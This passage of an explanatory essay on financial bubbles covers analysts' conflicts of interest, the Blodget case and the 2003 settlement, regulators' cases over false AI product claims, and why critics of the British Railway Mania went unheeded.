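Professionals did most of the buying while prices rose, and individuals did most of it while the sector lost 73% of its value in a year. Hedge funds bought the most relative to their size, but they owned only about 6% of the sector at the peak, and mutual funds and independent investment advisers put in more money.

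Daily records show that institutions started selling in mid-March 2000, while customers of discount brokers bought faster. Institutions typically bought an individual share until the day before its price peaked, then sold quickly. Griffin and colleagues found little sign that founders' sales of newly released shares had set off the fall. They concluded that the evidence supported Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which well-informed traders ride a bubble until they all sell together.

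The same evidence would fit professionals who did not know that prices were too high and merely followed the trend, buying until the rise stopped and then selling. Among large companies, the shares that institutions bought most heavily before the peak tended to do worse afterwards, which does not suggest that the institutions foresaw the fall.

Some professionals seem to have followed the trend. *Inexperienced investors and bubbles* (Greenwood and Nagel, 2009) compared American mutual fund managers by age, as a rough measure of experience. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology shares than older managers with a similar investment style. They bought more as prices rose and cut back as prices fell, while older managers did not chase the trend. Clients also put large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak, which made their purchases matter more. Young managers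 without an established record might be expected to hold roughly what similar funds hold, but these managers moved away from it. That suggests they bought more out of belief than caution, although age might also reflect familiarity with the new technology.

### Doubt in private, participation in public

The sociologists Turco and Zuckerman interviewed private equity investors for *So You Think You Can Dance?* (2014). Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, to sell them later at a profit. The interviews took place both during the industry's boom of the mid-2000s and after it ended. The interviews during the boom matter because people tend to recall, once prices have collapsed, that they had doubted all along.

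Many of these professionals publicly took part in the boom despite privately doubting the prices. Turco and Zuckerman compared this with witch hunts, unpopular social norms and authoritarian regimes, in which people publicly uphold what they do not privately believe. They suggested that bubbles may come less from errors about what assets are worth than from the difficulty of reading a complicated social and competitive situation. A private equity manager who thinks prices are a fifth too high still has to guess whether banks will keep lending next year, whether a rival will buy the company if she does not, and whether her investors will back her next fund if she leaves their money unspent.

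She cannot bet against the price either, because nobody can borrow and sell shares in a company with a single private owner. She can only decline to bid, and then someone more hopeful buys the company at whatever price they are willing to pay.

Doubts about the private equity boom were public. Lashinsky wrote in *How the private equity boom will end* (May 2007) that signs of a bubble were everywhere and that the mood resembled the technology industry's in 1999. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, a large lender to private equity, told the Financial Times that while the music was playing you had to get up and dance. The worldwide value of buyouts fell from $527.7 billion in early 2007 to $124.7 billion by mid-2008, according to Lee and Sunesson.

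Some investors who doubt a market buy because they think their own deals are exceptions, rather than to ride the boom. Fortune's *Private equity's doughnut hole* (2013) describes investors who thought other firms were overpaying but that their own latest purchase was worth the price, a view the columnist had heard from virtually everyone. In that case, a survey of the industry would find sceptics almost everywhere, even though their purchases suggested confidence. Each buyer would be sincere about both, and the market as a whole could still be overpriced.

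The sceptics in private equity may also have been too gloomy. The business school HEC Paris and Golding Capital Partners studied 303 buyouts made between 2006 and 2008, near the top of the boom. Fortune's *How private equity performs in a financial crisis* (2013) reports that these had returned 5.1% by the end of 2011, while a comparable investment in public shares had lost 15.4%. Golding invests in private equity funds, so it stood to gain from a favourable result. If the figures are right, professionals who doubted the prices and bought anyway did better than they would have in the stock market.

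## What do executives, analysts and journalists gain from enthusiasm, and do they believe it?

Investors get much of what they know about a new technology from company executives, the analysts who cover the companies, and journalists. A boom tends to help all three. Executives can raise money cheaply, analysts who praise a company may help their bank win its business, and magazines sell more advertising. This gives them a reason to spread enthusiasm, but people whose living depends on a technology often sincerely believe in it.

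### Analysts and the banks that employ them

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank manages the sale for a fee. The same bank usually employs analysts who tell its customers which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts who helped to win such sales could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of other analysts. It also cites a Morgan Stanley memo setting out a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

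Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991, before the internet boom. Rules barred the bank managing each sale from publishing an opinion for 25 days afterwards. In the month after that, these banks' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The table compares the shares' returns with those of companies of similar size.

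| Return on the recommended shares | Analyst at the bank that sold them | Analyst at another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Following 12 months | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The banks' analysts tended to recommend their clients' shares after the price had slipped, when the clients most needed help. Investors reacted less to these recommendations than to those from other banks' analysts, though the difference over three days could be due to chance, and they still did not discount them enough. At 12 of the 14 largest banks, recommended shares did worse when the bank itself had managed the share sale than when another bank had, so a few poor banks were not responsible for the result. If a bank's own clients were as likely to do better as worse, 12 or more of the 14 banks would show this pattern less than once in a hundred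 times.

The analysts could still have been sincere. A company tends to hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the bank's analyst may have been optimistic from the start. Michaely and Womack could not tell from their data whether this or a conflict of interest was the explanation, so they asked 26 finance professionals which was more likely. All 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 investment bankers chose the conflict of interest. A poll of 26 people can't settle the matter, but the bankers' answers carry some weight because they were unflattering to bankers.

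Economists also disagree about how much harm the bias did. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, included companies that a bank only hoped to win as clients, and found that analysts were more favourable when their employers depended more on investment banking, especially in the late 1990s. But investors seemed to allow for this, and the shares did no worse over the next year. Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, argued that the conflicts helped markets. A company that makes optimistic statements risks a lawsuit if they turn out wrong, so in his view favourable research from its bank was a credible way to pass on good news. His argument is less convincing if the bank praises nearly every client.

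Forecasts also affect an analyst's career. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tracked how about 12,000 analysts moved between more and less prestigious firms from 1983 to 2000. Accurate forecasters did better, but among equally accurate analysts, so did those who were more optimistic than their colleagues. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less for analysts covering their own bank's clients, and for analysts generally during the late 1990s.

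Reputational herding depends on employers punishing people who are wrong alone. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) provides some evidence that they do. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making forecasts far from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate. A young analyst who doubted internet shares in 1999 therefore risked more than an established one, and had more to gain from optimism.

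### Blodget and Cohen

On 16 December 1998 Henry Blodget, an analyst at the brokerage CIBC Oppenheimer, said that Amazon's shares would reach $400. They rose 19% that day, according to CNNfn's *Amazon soars on $400 target* (1998). The next day Jonathan Cohen, who covered internet companies for the much larger Merrill Lynch, valued them at $50. CBS News' *The Amazon.com Debate, Round II* reports that Cohen thought bookselling could never earn much profit, while Blodget expected annual revenue of $10 billion within five years.

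Amazon passed $400 three weeks later. Cohen soon left for Wit Capital, a small online investment bank, and in February 1999 Merrill hired Blodget in his place. It is not clear that Merrill wanted Cohen gone because of his doubts. The link is clearer for John Olson, who covered energy companies at Merrill and lost his job in the late 1990s. He was sceptical of Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Enron gave no banking work to firms whose analysts would not recommend its shares.

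Whether Blodget or Cohen was right about Amazon's share price depends on the date. Elfenbein (2013), in *Amazon Breaks $1,600*, notes that the shares fell to about $6 after September 2001. Amazon had by then split each 1998 share into six, so a 1998 share was worth about $36, below even Cohen's figure. By January 2013 it was worth $1,600. Blodget was right about the technology but too hopeful about its pace, since Amazon's revenue did not reach $10 billion until 2006.

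At Merrill, Blodget became the top-ranked internet analyst in the United States. The firm rated shares on a five-point scale from "buy" to "sell", and he never gave an internet share either of the two lowest ratings. A junior colleague told a client in September 2000 that "we don't cover anything below a 3". Merrill encouraged its internet analysts to help its bankers, and Blodget estimated that his group had worked on deals worth about $115 million to the firm in a year. These details come from the *Complaint* against him by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, which compared his published ratings with his e-mails in 2003.

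| Company | Published rating | What Blodget wrote privately |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSpace, October 2000 | Buy | He wanted to "rip this piece of junk off whatever list it's on" |
| Excite@Home, January 2001 | Accumulate | "as a standalone business, it's falling apart" |
| GoTo.com, January 2001 | Neutral for the next year, then buy | Asked what was interesting about it besides banking fees: "nothin" |

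InfoSpace's shares had traded at $140 in January 2000. Merrill kept its top rating on them until December, when they had fallen below $14.

The e-mails are good evidence that Merrill published ratings its analysts did not believe, but weaker evidence of what the analysts believed during the boom. The first e-mail in the complaint to cast doubt on a share was sent in March 2000, days before the Nasdaq peaked, and most were sent after prices had fallen a long way. In October 1999 Blodget had publicly called internet shares "fantastically expensive" and said that 75% of the companies would fail or find a buyer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Noted Analyst Sees Net Stock Shakeout*. He still put $700,000 of his own money into technology shares early in 2000 and lost most of it, according to *Henry Blodget*, an online encyclopaedia article. He may have thought that most of the companies would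 fail but that he could pick the survivors.

His private opinions were not always better than his published ones. When he told a client there was nothing interesting about GoTo, its shares traded at about $10. Five months later they traded above $26. Yahoo bought the company in 2003 for about $1.6 billion, mainly for its system of selling advertisements beside search results.

### What the 2003 settlement changed

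In April 2003 ten large firms, including Merrill, settled with the SEC, the New York attorney general and other regulators without admitting or denying the charges. According to an SEC fact sheet, they agreed to pay $875 million in penalties and returned profits, $432.5 million to provide their customers with independent research, and $80 million for investor education. Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry. Jack Grubman, who had covered telephone companies at Salomon Smith Barney, paid $15 million and accepted a similar ban.

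The firms had to separate research from investment banking and give each its own managers and budget. Bankers could no longer judge analysts or influence their pay, and analysts could no longer help win clients. Each firm also had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and forecasts every quarter, which made the analysts' records easier to check.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that after the settlement and related rules, analysts issued fewer optimistic recommendations, and those at banks with a tie to the company were no longer more likely than others to issue them. But recommendations in general also became less informative. Some firms still used favourable research to win business. In 2014 FINRA, the industry's own regulator, fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for offering it to the retailer Toys "R" Us when they were competing to manage its share sale.

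Analysts' career ambitions can also bias their forecasts, a source of bias the settlement did not address. Researchers at Exeter and Harvard found that analysts who covered banks made biased forecasts for the banks that might one day employ them, and that the most biased analysts tended to move to better jobs, according to the University of Exeter's *Investors losing out to analysts' career aspirations*.

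### Executives and their companies' names

Executives can profit from enthusiasm more directly, because a higher share price lets a company raise money or buy rivals while issuing fewer shares. During the internet boom, some raised the price by changing the company's name. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that adopted an internet-style name, such as one ending in ".com", in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares beat comparable ones by about 74%.

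The shares of companies with little or no internet business rose about as much as the others, so real changes of business, which might justify a rise, don't seem to explain the gains. The gains also did not fade in the following months, so anyone who bet against these companies straight away would have been disappointed. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005) found that after the crash, companies that dropped ".com" from their names beat comparable shares by about 64% over 60 days. Many of the companies were small, so these large percentages involved modest amounts of money.

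Name changes are better evidence of what investors believed than of what executives believed, because a chief executive had the same reason to change the company's name whether they thought the internet would transform everything or thought it was a fad.

### False claims about AI

Companies that call themselves AI companies have similar reasons to exaggerate, and since 2024 American regulators have brought cases against some that made false claims. Most of the cases come from the SEC, which protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

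| Company | What it claimed | What regulators alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay, September 2024 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested this | $193,000 payment |
| Presto, January 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human staff | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
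| Nate, April 2025 | AI completed purchases in online shops | Workers abroad completed them by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |
| Workado, April 2025 | Its detector spotted AI writing with 98% accuracy | 53% on general text | Order to stop |

The penalties were small, except that Nate's founder, who had raised more than $42 million, faced prison if convicted. The companies were also small, and a list of prosecutions doesn't measure how common false claims are. Regulators' willingness to bring such cases can also change. In December 2025, for example, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews.

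These cases all concern what a product could do at the time, which an investigator can check, but most hype is about the future. Since 1995 American law has protected listed companies from most private lawsuits over forecasts that carry suitable warnings. An executive who says her software already replaces lawyers may be breaking the law, but she usually is not if she says it will do so in five years, even if her evidence is no better.

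### The investment race

Executives who doubt a technology may still spend heavily on it because they fear what their rivals will do. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend $10 billion on a network for a new technology, and both think it has only a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds and only one company has built a network, that company takes $40 billion of business from the other. If both have built one, neither takes any business from the other. The table shows the average change in one company's value, in billions of dollars.

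| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | −10 | +2 |
| Company waits | −12 | 0 |

If the company waits while its rival builds, it has a 30% chance of losing 40, an average loss of 12. If it builds while its rival waits, it gains 12 on average and spends 10. Building is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so both companies build and each loses the 10 it spent. Both would have been better off waiting, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to that. Building is the better choice whenever the chance of success is above 25%, which is the cost of the network (10) divided by the business at stake (40). So two companies can create a boom in spending on a technology even when both boards expect it to fail.

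The result depends on how hard it is to catch up. Suppose a company that waited could build later for the same $10 billion and win back half of what it lost. If the technology succeeded, waiting would cost it $30 billion instead of $40 billion. That is $9 billion on average, less than the $10 billion it would spend by building now. A company that built while its rival waited would lose $4 billion on average, because the rival could recover later, so both would wait. Latecomers sometimes do well. Global Crossing spent billions of dollars on its fibre network, and in 2003 a Singaporean company bought a majority stake in the business out of bankruptcy for $250 million.

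The race argument is about what sensible executives would do. It is hard to test, because an executive who simply likes running a large company can also blame rivals for the spending. But some executives describe their choice this way. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much.

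Shareholders bear the losses in the table. Customers may benefit, since prices are usually lower with two networks than with one. Reputational herding applies here too, so executives may gain even if shareholders lose.

### Journalists

Booms also bring journalists readers, sources and advertisers. *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about internet business, sold more advertising pages in 2000 than any other American magazine, and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, found that three American personal finance publications were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had advertised with them, but found no such pattern at two national newspapers. The recommended funds did about as well afterwards as those unbiased editors would have chosen, so readers lost little.

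In *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009) set out to measure how far the press inflated internet shares. They read 171,488 news items from 1996 to 2000 about 458 internet companies that had recently gone public and 458 similar companies in other industries, and labelled each item good, neutral or bad news. The internet companies received more coverage, and it was more favourable than the other companies' coverage while prices were rising and more unfavourable while prices were falling.

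Good news about a company raised its share price the next day, but the effect was smaller for internet companies during the boom, which suggests that investors were already allowing for the press's excitement. Between January 1997 and the peak in March 2000, internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than non-internet shares. The difference in news coverage explained only 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points.

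That is strong evidence against blaming the boom on reporters' coverage of particular companies. It is weaker evidence about the effect of general articles about the internet, which could have made investors keener on all the companies without naming any of them. Enthusiastic articles may also have affected people who did not buy shares, such as executives deciding what to build.

### Did they believe it?

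In March 2000, as internet shares peaked, Duke University asked chief financial officers about their own companies' shares. Zweig, in *When the Bubble Burst*, reports that 82% thought them too cheap, 15% about right and only 3% too expensive. Financial officers have reasons to call their companies' shares cheap, and many worked in older industries whose shares were out of favour. Even so, the 82% were probably not all pretending.

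How people invest their own money is better evidence of what they believe. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used Parliament's printed lists from 1845 and 1846 of people who had promised money to new railways. Directors of existing railways had promised 15.3% of the total. Members of the committees promoting new lines had put up 18.5% of the money for their own lines.

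These insiders did no better overall than other experienced investors. Directors of established railways tended to choose lines that did better in the long run, but committee members chose worse lines than average. Campbell and Turner concluded that the promoters were not cheating the public. However, the lists record only what people signed up for. Subscribers paid a deposit and received a certificate they could sell, although they remained liable for the company's debts until Parliament approved the line. An insider could therefore have promised a lot of money and sold early.

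Quinn and Turner (2025), in *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?*, looked at what insiders did later in a boom. Shares in British bicycle companies nearly trebled in the early months of 1896, then fell 73% from their peak by the end of 1898. Companies had to file a list of their shareholders each year, and Quinn and Turner found lists from before and after the peak for 25 of them. Directors held an average of 25.6% of their own company's shares before the peak and 20.1% afterwards. Other people who worked in the bicycle trade also reduced their holdings. All 25 companies later went bankrupt or closed on bad terms for shareholders.

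Directors of any new company might sell some of their shares after its launch, so Quinn and Turner checked 11 new companies in other industries, including tea, hotels and dairy products, whose shares had not crashed. Those companies' directors had increased their holdings. The companies were larger than the bicycle makers and all based in London, among other differences, but the contrast suggests that the bicycle directors knew something that other investors did not.

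Most of the losses fell on people with some experience of trading shares. Many of the shareholders left holding bicycle shares were gentlemen (wealthy men with no occupation) who lived near a stock exchange and traded often. Gentlemen made up 15.6% of the shareholders before the peak and 31% afterwards. Quinn and Turner think these men knew enough to feel confident but not enough to trade well.

The railway and bicycle studies seem to disagree about insiders because they measure different moments. Railway promoters signed up for shares at the start of a venture, when they may have believed in it. Bicycle directors sold once they could see their own orders and their rivals' new factories, which outside shareholders could not see. The lists can't show whether the directors sold near the top or only once prices were falling. The directors' share of their companies fell by about a fifth, and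 they would have had good reason to sell much more if they had believed nothing they told the public.

The best test of belief comes from the American housing boom, because it is based on homes that people in the mortgage business bought for themselves. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) traced the homes of 400 middle managers who packaged and sold mortgage investments. Managers who knew that house prices were about to collapse should have sold their own homes or at least put off buying. Instead, between 2004 and 2006, the managers were more likely to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one than either lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. Their homes then did worse as investments than those of the other two groups.

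The people who sold mortgage investments seem to have believed in the housing boom at least as much as their neighbours did. The study covers middle managers, and their superiors may have known better. It also doesn't rule out that the managers misled customers about particular loans.

Arguing for a claim may make people believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where teams are randomly assigned a side to argue. Debaters came to think that the facts favoured their assigned side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor paying debaters ten times as much for accurate answers removed it. Analysts and executives who spend years arguing for one company have far longer to convince themselves, and lose more by changing their minds.

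## Why were the sceptics of the Railway Mania ignored?

During the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, prominent critics published warnings for years. They included *The Times*, Britain's most influential newspaper; *The Economist*, a respected new weekly; and James Morrison, a member of Parliament who may have been the richest man in the world. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), Odlyzko, the mathematician who disputed the claims about internet traffic in the 1990s, tried to explain why investors carried on despite the warnings. He concluded that most of the critics had warned about the wrong danger.

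### The course of the boom

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Investors put down a small deposit, for example £2 on a £50 share, and the company called for the rest in instalments as it built. The miles Parliament authorised each year therefore show how much railway companies planned to build, and most of the spending came later.

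| Year | Miles authorised | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | A long depression ended after a good harvest |
| 1844 | 805 | Promoters started many new companies |
| 1845 | 2,700 | The railway share index peaked at 167.9 in July |
| 1846 | 4,538 | Parliament approved many of the schemes drawn up in late 1845 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | Spending peaked, and a financial crisis struck in the autumn |
| 1848 | 371 | Revolutions broke out across Europe |
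| 1850 | 8 | Promotion had almost stopped |

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway when the boom began. In 1847 investors spent about £44 million on building more, while the national government's whole budget was about £50 million. By then share prices had been falling for two years. The share index reached its lowest point, 60.5, in October 1849, 64% below its peak.

Investors thus had four years to change their minds, but they were not entirely free to do so. Anyone who had subscribed for a £50 share owed the company the full £50. Finishing a half-built line might also earn a small return, while abandoning it would earn nothing. Continued spending in 1848 is therefore weak evidence that shareholders still believed in their lines. Their decisions in 1845 and 1846, when they could more easily have stayed out, are better evidence of what they believed.

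### Warnings about money

In the 1830s, sceptics asked whether enough people would use the railways, whether engineers would keep to their estimates, and whether the country had enough money to build the lines. By 1845 the public argument was almost entirely about money.

*The Economist* first raised the alarm in April 1845, arguing that railways would draw capital away from other uses. That October its founder and editor, James Wilson, estimated that Britain saved about £60 million a year for new investment of every kind. He argued that if railways drew too heavily on this, wages, interest rates and imports would rise, as they had during the wars against Napoleon. Odlyzko considers this the best economic analysis by any critic. But Wilson also thought it hard to name a place where a railway might not eventually pay, and in November he advised the owners of established lines to keep their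 shares. Prices were then 10% to 15% below their peak and had much further to fall. Some readers quoted his £60 million as the amount that Britain could safely spend on railways alone.

*The Times* joined the sceptics on 1 July 1845, asking where the money would come from. For months it attacked the boom in its editorials and business column, and it reprinted "The Glenmutchkin Railway", William Aytoun's satire about two idlers who promote a worthless line. Yet its editors also had high hopes for railways, and in March 1846 the paper suggested that within thirty years the industry would have absorbed £1,000 million and be earning £50 million a year. That meant investing about £33 million a year, a pace the paper thought natural. Investors spent about that much on average from 1846 to 1849, and still lost heavily.

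Morrison had made his fortune as a clothing wholesaler by selling large quantities at low prices. He feared that railways would become monopolies and charge too much, and he wanted Parliament to limit their profits to 6% or 7% of capital. By 1849 shareholders were earning far less than that. Morrison predicted the long run well. In 1846 he wrote that in 20 or 30 years British railways might earn £28 million a year, which implied £560 million of capital at a 5% return. Capital reached £560 million in 1872, and profits reached £28 million in 1875. But many investors were counting on profits of that size by about 1850, and Morrison never pointed out the difference in timing.

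These critics gave investors little personal reason to hold back. Anyone who believed *The Times* might worry about the economy, but could also conclude that the few lines that raised enough money would face little competition. The warnings may even have hurried some people. In 1845 a rumour spread that the government would soon refuse to register new projects, which was a good reason to start one immediately.

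Critics and promoters mostly agreed that Britain would need 20,000 to 30,000 miles of railway, but disagreed about how fast to build it. Even Charles Mackay, whose *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds* (1841) is still the best-known book on manias, shared the enthusiasm. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) examines the editorials from his time as editor of a Glasgow newspaper. In October 1845 Mackay declared that railways, unlike the South Sea scheme of 1720, had a "broad and secure" foundation.

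### Lardner's calculation

Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, came closest of the critics to identifying the real problem. In October 1846 the *Edinburgh Review*, one of Britain's leading journals, published his long survey of the railway industry. He assumed that companies had found the money and finished the lines, and asked how much the public would then have to spend on them.

Existing railways took about £3,000 a year per mile from passengers and freight, which gave their owners a profit of about 5%. Parliament had authorised about 9,000 miles. For the new lines to do as well, the public would have to spend

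9,000 miles × £3,000 = £27 million a year

Spending in 1845 was about £6 million. Lardner worked out that passenger numbers would have to rise from nearly 34 million a year to 153 million.

Most investors wanted more than 5%. Odlyzko extended the calculation to cover their hopes, which amounts to this formula:

revenue needed = capital × expected return / (1 − share of revenue spent on running the railway)

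In late 1845 enthusiasts expected investment in railways to reach as much as £400 million by about 1850, and to earn 10% a year. If a third of revenue went on running the trains, the industry would need revenue of £60 million a year (400 × 0.10 / (2/3)), ten times what it earned in 1845. By late 1846 enthusiasts were less ambitious, but even £200 million of capital would have required revenue of £30 million a year.

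Odlyzko argues that investors could have found out how unlikely this was from figures already in print. Stagecoaches were taxed on their seats and routes, and a well-known statistical book had used the tax records to estimate coach travel in 1834. The coaches had offered 597 million passenger-miles (one passenger carried one mile) and were about three-fifths full, so people had travelled about 358 million miles. The standard forecasting method of the 1830s assumed that a railway would double the coach travel along its route, and passengers paid about twopence a mile. With 240 pence to the pound, a railway system that replaced every coach would earn 358 million × 2 × 2 / 240, or about £6 million a year, from passengers. Freight would add about £3 million, for a total of £9 million, less than a third of what investors needed.

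Railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, more than 50% above this estimate, because the economy kept growing and freight brought in £6.9 million. An investor in 1846 could therefore have had good reason to distrust the coach figures. Lardner's simpler method, which needed no estimate of demand, gave too high a figure. At £3,000 a mile, the nearly 7,000 miles open in 1851 would have earned about £21 million, but they actually earned about £2,100 a mile. He had calculated only the revenue the lines would need, which should have prompted investors to ask where it would come from.

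Few people noticed Lardner's passage, which took up about 200 words of a 25,000-word article. He dropped the subject, saying he had no room to pursue it, and never told investors that they were likely to lose money. Reviewers mostly wrote about other parts of the article. Odlyzko found only one British editor who may have understood the passage, but at least two American writers who did. Lardner had also damaged his reputation. He had publicly doubted that steamships could cross the Atlantic, which they did in 1838, and in 1840 he had eloped with another man's wife. The journal did not print his name, but several reviewers guessed it.

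From July 1847, Robert Lucas Nash published tables of individual railway companies' traffic and "dissections" of their accounts in a weekly list of railway shares, according to Odlyzko, in *Source materials about early railroads*. He pointed out problems that later got several lines into serious trouble, but investors mostly ignored him at first. They seem to have listened eventually, since Odlyzko (2011), in *The collapse of the Railway Mania, the development of capital markets*, reports that people at the time credited Nash with setting off a market crash. By then companies had already spent much of the money.

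### Where the money went

The forecasts that companies gave Parliament implied profits of about 7%. Odlyzko lists three errors in them. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, operating costs took about 50% of revenue instead of the forecast 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. The table adds these errors one at a time for a line planned to cost £100,000, with revenue 35% below forecast.

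| | Cost of the line | Yearly revenue | Yearly profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | £100,000 | £11,700 | £7,000 | 7.0% |
| Construction costs 50% more | £150,000 | £11,700 | £7,000 | 4.7% |
| Running costs also take half of revenue | £150,000 | £11,700 | £5,800 | 3.9% |
| Revenue is also 35% lower | £150,000 | £7,600 | £3,800 | 2.5% |

Each error alone would have left a return above 4%, which investors then thought acceptable for a fairly safe share. All three together brought the return below the 3% or so that government bonds paid.

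Many ordinary shareholders did worse than this. Established companies had bought or leased other lines in return for high payments, and had raised more money by borrowing or by issuing preference shares, which receive their dividends first. Ordinary shareholders got only what was left after the companies had paid the owners of those lines, the lenders and the preference shareholders, who nearly always did very well.

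Contemporaries tended to blame George Hudson, the "Railway King", whose false accounting came to light in 1849. Charlotte Brontë, whose shares in one of his companies had risen from £50 to £120 and then fallen to £20, complained of his "mis-management". But promoters in the 1830s had also been corrupt and incompetent, and their investors had eventually made money.

### The boom that paid off

British investors had been through a smaller railway mania only a few years before. In the mid-1830s promoters promised dividends of 10% to 15%, and sceptics had good reason to doubt them because only a couple of early lines had shown that railways could be profitable. Share prices rose quickly and then collapsed. The lines cost about twice the estimates to build, and Britain went through financial crises and a depression during construction.

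Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, shows that railways looked like a bad investment for years. In January 1840, a large group of the main railways, excluding three well-placed lines, had cost shareholders £18.0 million and was worth £14.9 million on the stock market. A few owners even paid people to take their shares so that they could avoid the remaining instalments. As the lines opened and trade recovered, dividends rose. Someone who had bought one share in the London and South Western Railway, one of the more successful lines, and taken up every later offer of new shares would have paid in £95.5 by the end of 1843 for shares then worth £172. In late 1844 these were paying 9.7% a year on the money invested. Most lines did less well, but their average return on shareholders' money in 1844 was about 5%, comfortably above that of government bonds.

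By 1845 the sceptics therefore seemed to have been refuted. When *The Times* attacked the new boom that autumn, a defender replied that the old lines were "triumphant successes". That was an exaggeration, but the doubters of the 1830s had been wrong about the price.

Railways in the 1830s had much more room for error. The three mistakes in the table cut the expected return by almost two thirds. A line that expected 10% to 15% would still have earned between 3.6% and 5.4%, but one that expected 7% would have earned only about 2.5%.

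Investors also drew the wrong lesson about falling prices from the earlier boom, after which those who held on through the slump of the late 1830s did better than those who sold. When prices fell after 1845, many observers blamed the instalments shareholders had to pay, and expected a recovery once companies stopped building. Investors who believed this could see each further fall as temporary, even after they had put too much money into lines that would never be profitable.

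John Ramsay McCulloch, the best-known British economist of the 1840s, had been saying since 1832 that railway shareholders would do poorly. He was finally right when he repeated this in 1846, but he had no new figures and had been wrong for fourteen years. The *Era*, a weekly newspaper for publicans, had a much better record. It had urged railway shareholders to hold on through the worst of the early 1840s, then warned of a new bubble before *The Times* or *The Economist* did. But it also gave opinions without calculations, and the rest of the press took little notice.

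### Why early warnings lose credibility

A few observers were already worried about a mania in early 1844, but prices kept rising until the summer of 1845. Each month without a crash made the doubters look less credible, which Odlyzko thinks usually happens in a bubble.

This loss of credibility is reasonable up to a point. Suppose an investor thinks railway shares are equally likely to be overpriced or fairly priced. She thinks overpriced shares have a 25% chance of crashing in any six months, and fairly priced shares a 5% chance. If a year passes without a crash, she should lower her estimate that they are overpriced from 50% to 38%, and after two years to 28%. But if the price has risen by half in the meantime and the lines' prospects are no better, the shares are more likely to be overpriced than before.

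Warnings that railways would struggle to raise enough money were particularly easy to discredit, because people could watch companies raising it. *The Times* predicted that fewer than one in ten of the new projects would be built for years to come, but investors then saw a great deal of building. The warnings had some basis, as one report estimated that railways would have spent about £64 million in 1847, instead of £44 million, if money had been easier to raise. But neither the shortage nor its end was evidence of how many people would use the trains.

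### The forecasters nobody missed

Railway companies hired specialists called *traffic takers* to forecast demand. They counted the coaches and goods wagons on a route and estimated what a railway there would earn, usually assuming that the number of passengers would double.

Estimates of railway revenue in the 1830s had been good. For the line that became the London and South Western, one set of coach figures implied a yearly revenue of £344,000, and a later set from the coach owner William Chaplin implied £355,000. The line earned less at first, but its revenue for 1845 was almost exactly halfway between the two.

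During the Mania, traffic takers forecast profits of about 7%, but investors who hoped for at least 10% thought these forecasts too cautious. People often said that traffic had exceeded even the most hopeful expectations. This was true of passenger numbers but usually not of revenue. Between 1843 and 1846, third-class travel on the ten largest railways rose by 187% and first-class travel by 33%, but passenger revenue rose by only 41%.

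As the boom grew, many promoters stopped presenting traffic forecasts and relied on the names of respectable committee members to attract investors. In 1847 Chaplin, by then chairman of the London and South Western, told its shareholders that strong passenger numbers on a new branch showed there was little need for traffic evidence, although his own figures of ten years earlier had predicted the company's revenue very well. Odlyzko suspects that promoters found the traffic takers too honest and were glad to be rid of them, but admits that his evidence is weak.

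The traffic takers' forecasts were also too high when added together. Their estimates for the lines approved by 1846 implied a total revenue of at least £24 million a year, but railways earned only about £15 million in 1852. Odlyzko suspects double counting. If three companies planned lines serving the same two towns, each could count the same coach passengers. Each forecast could be sensible even if the total was impossible, and nobody was responsible for checking the total.

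### Short-sighted or deluded?

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, is less critical of the investors. He collected weekly share prices and dividends from 1843 to 1850 for the established railways and for 22 large companies in other industries. In August 1845, when prices peaked, dividends averaged 3.15% of the share price for the railways and 4.26% for the other companies. Investors were paying more for each pound of railway dividend, which would make sense if they expected railway dividends to grow faster.

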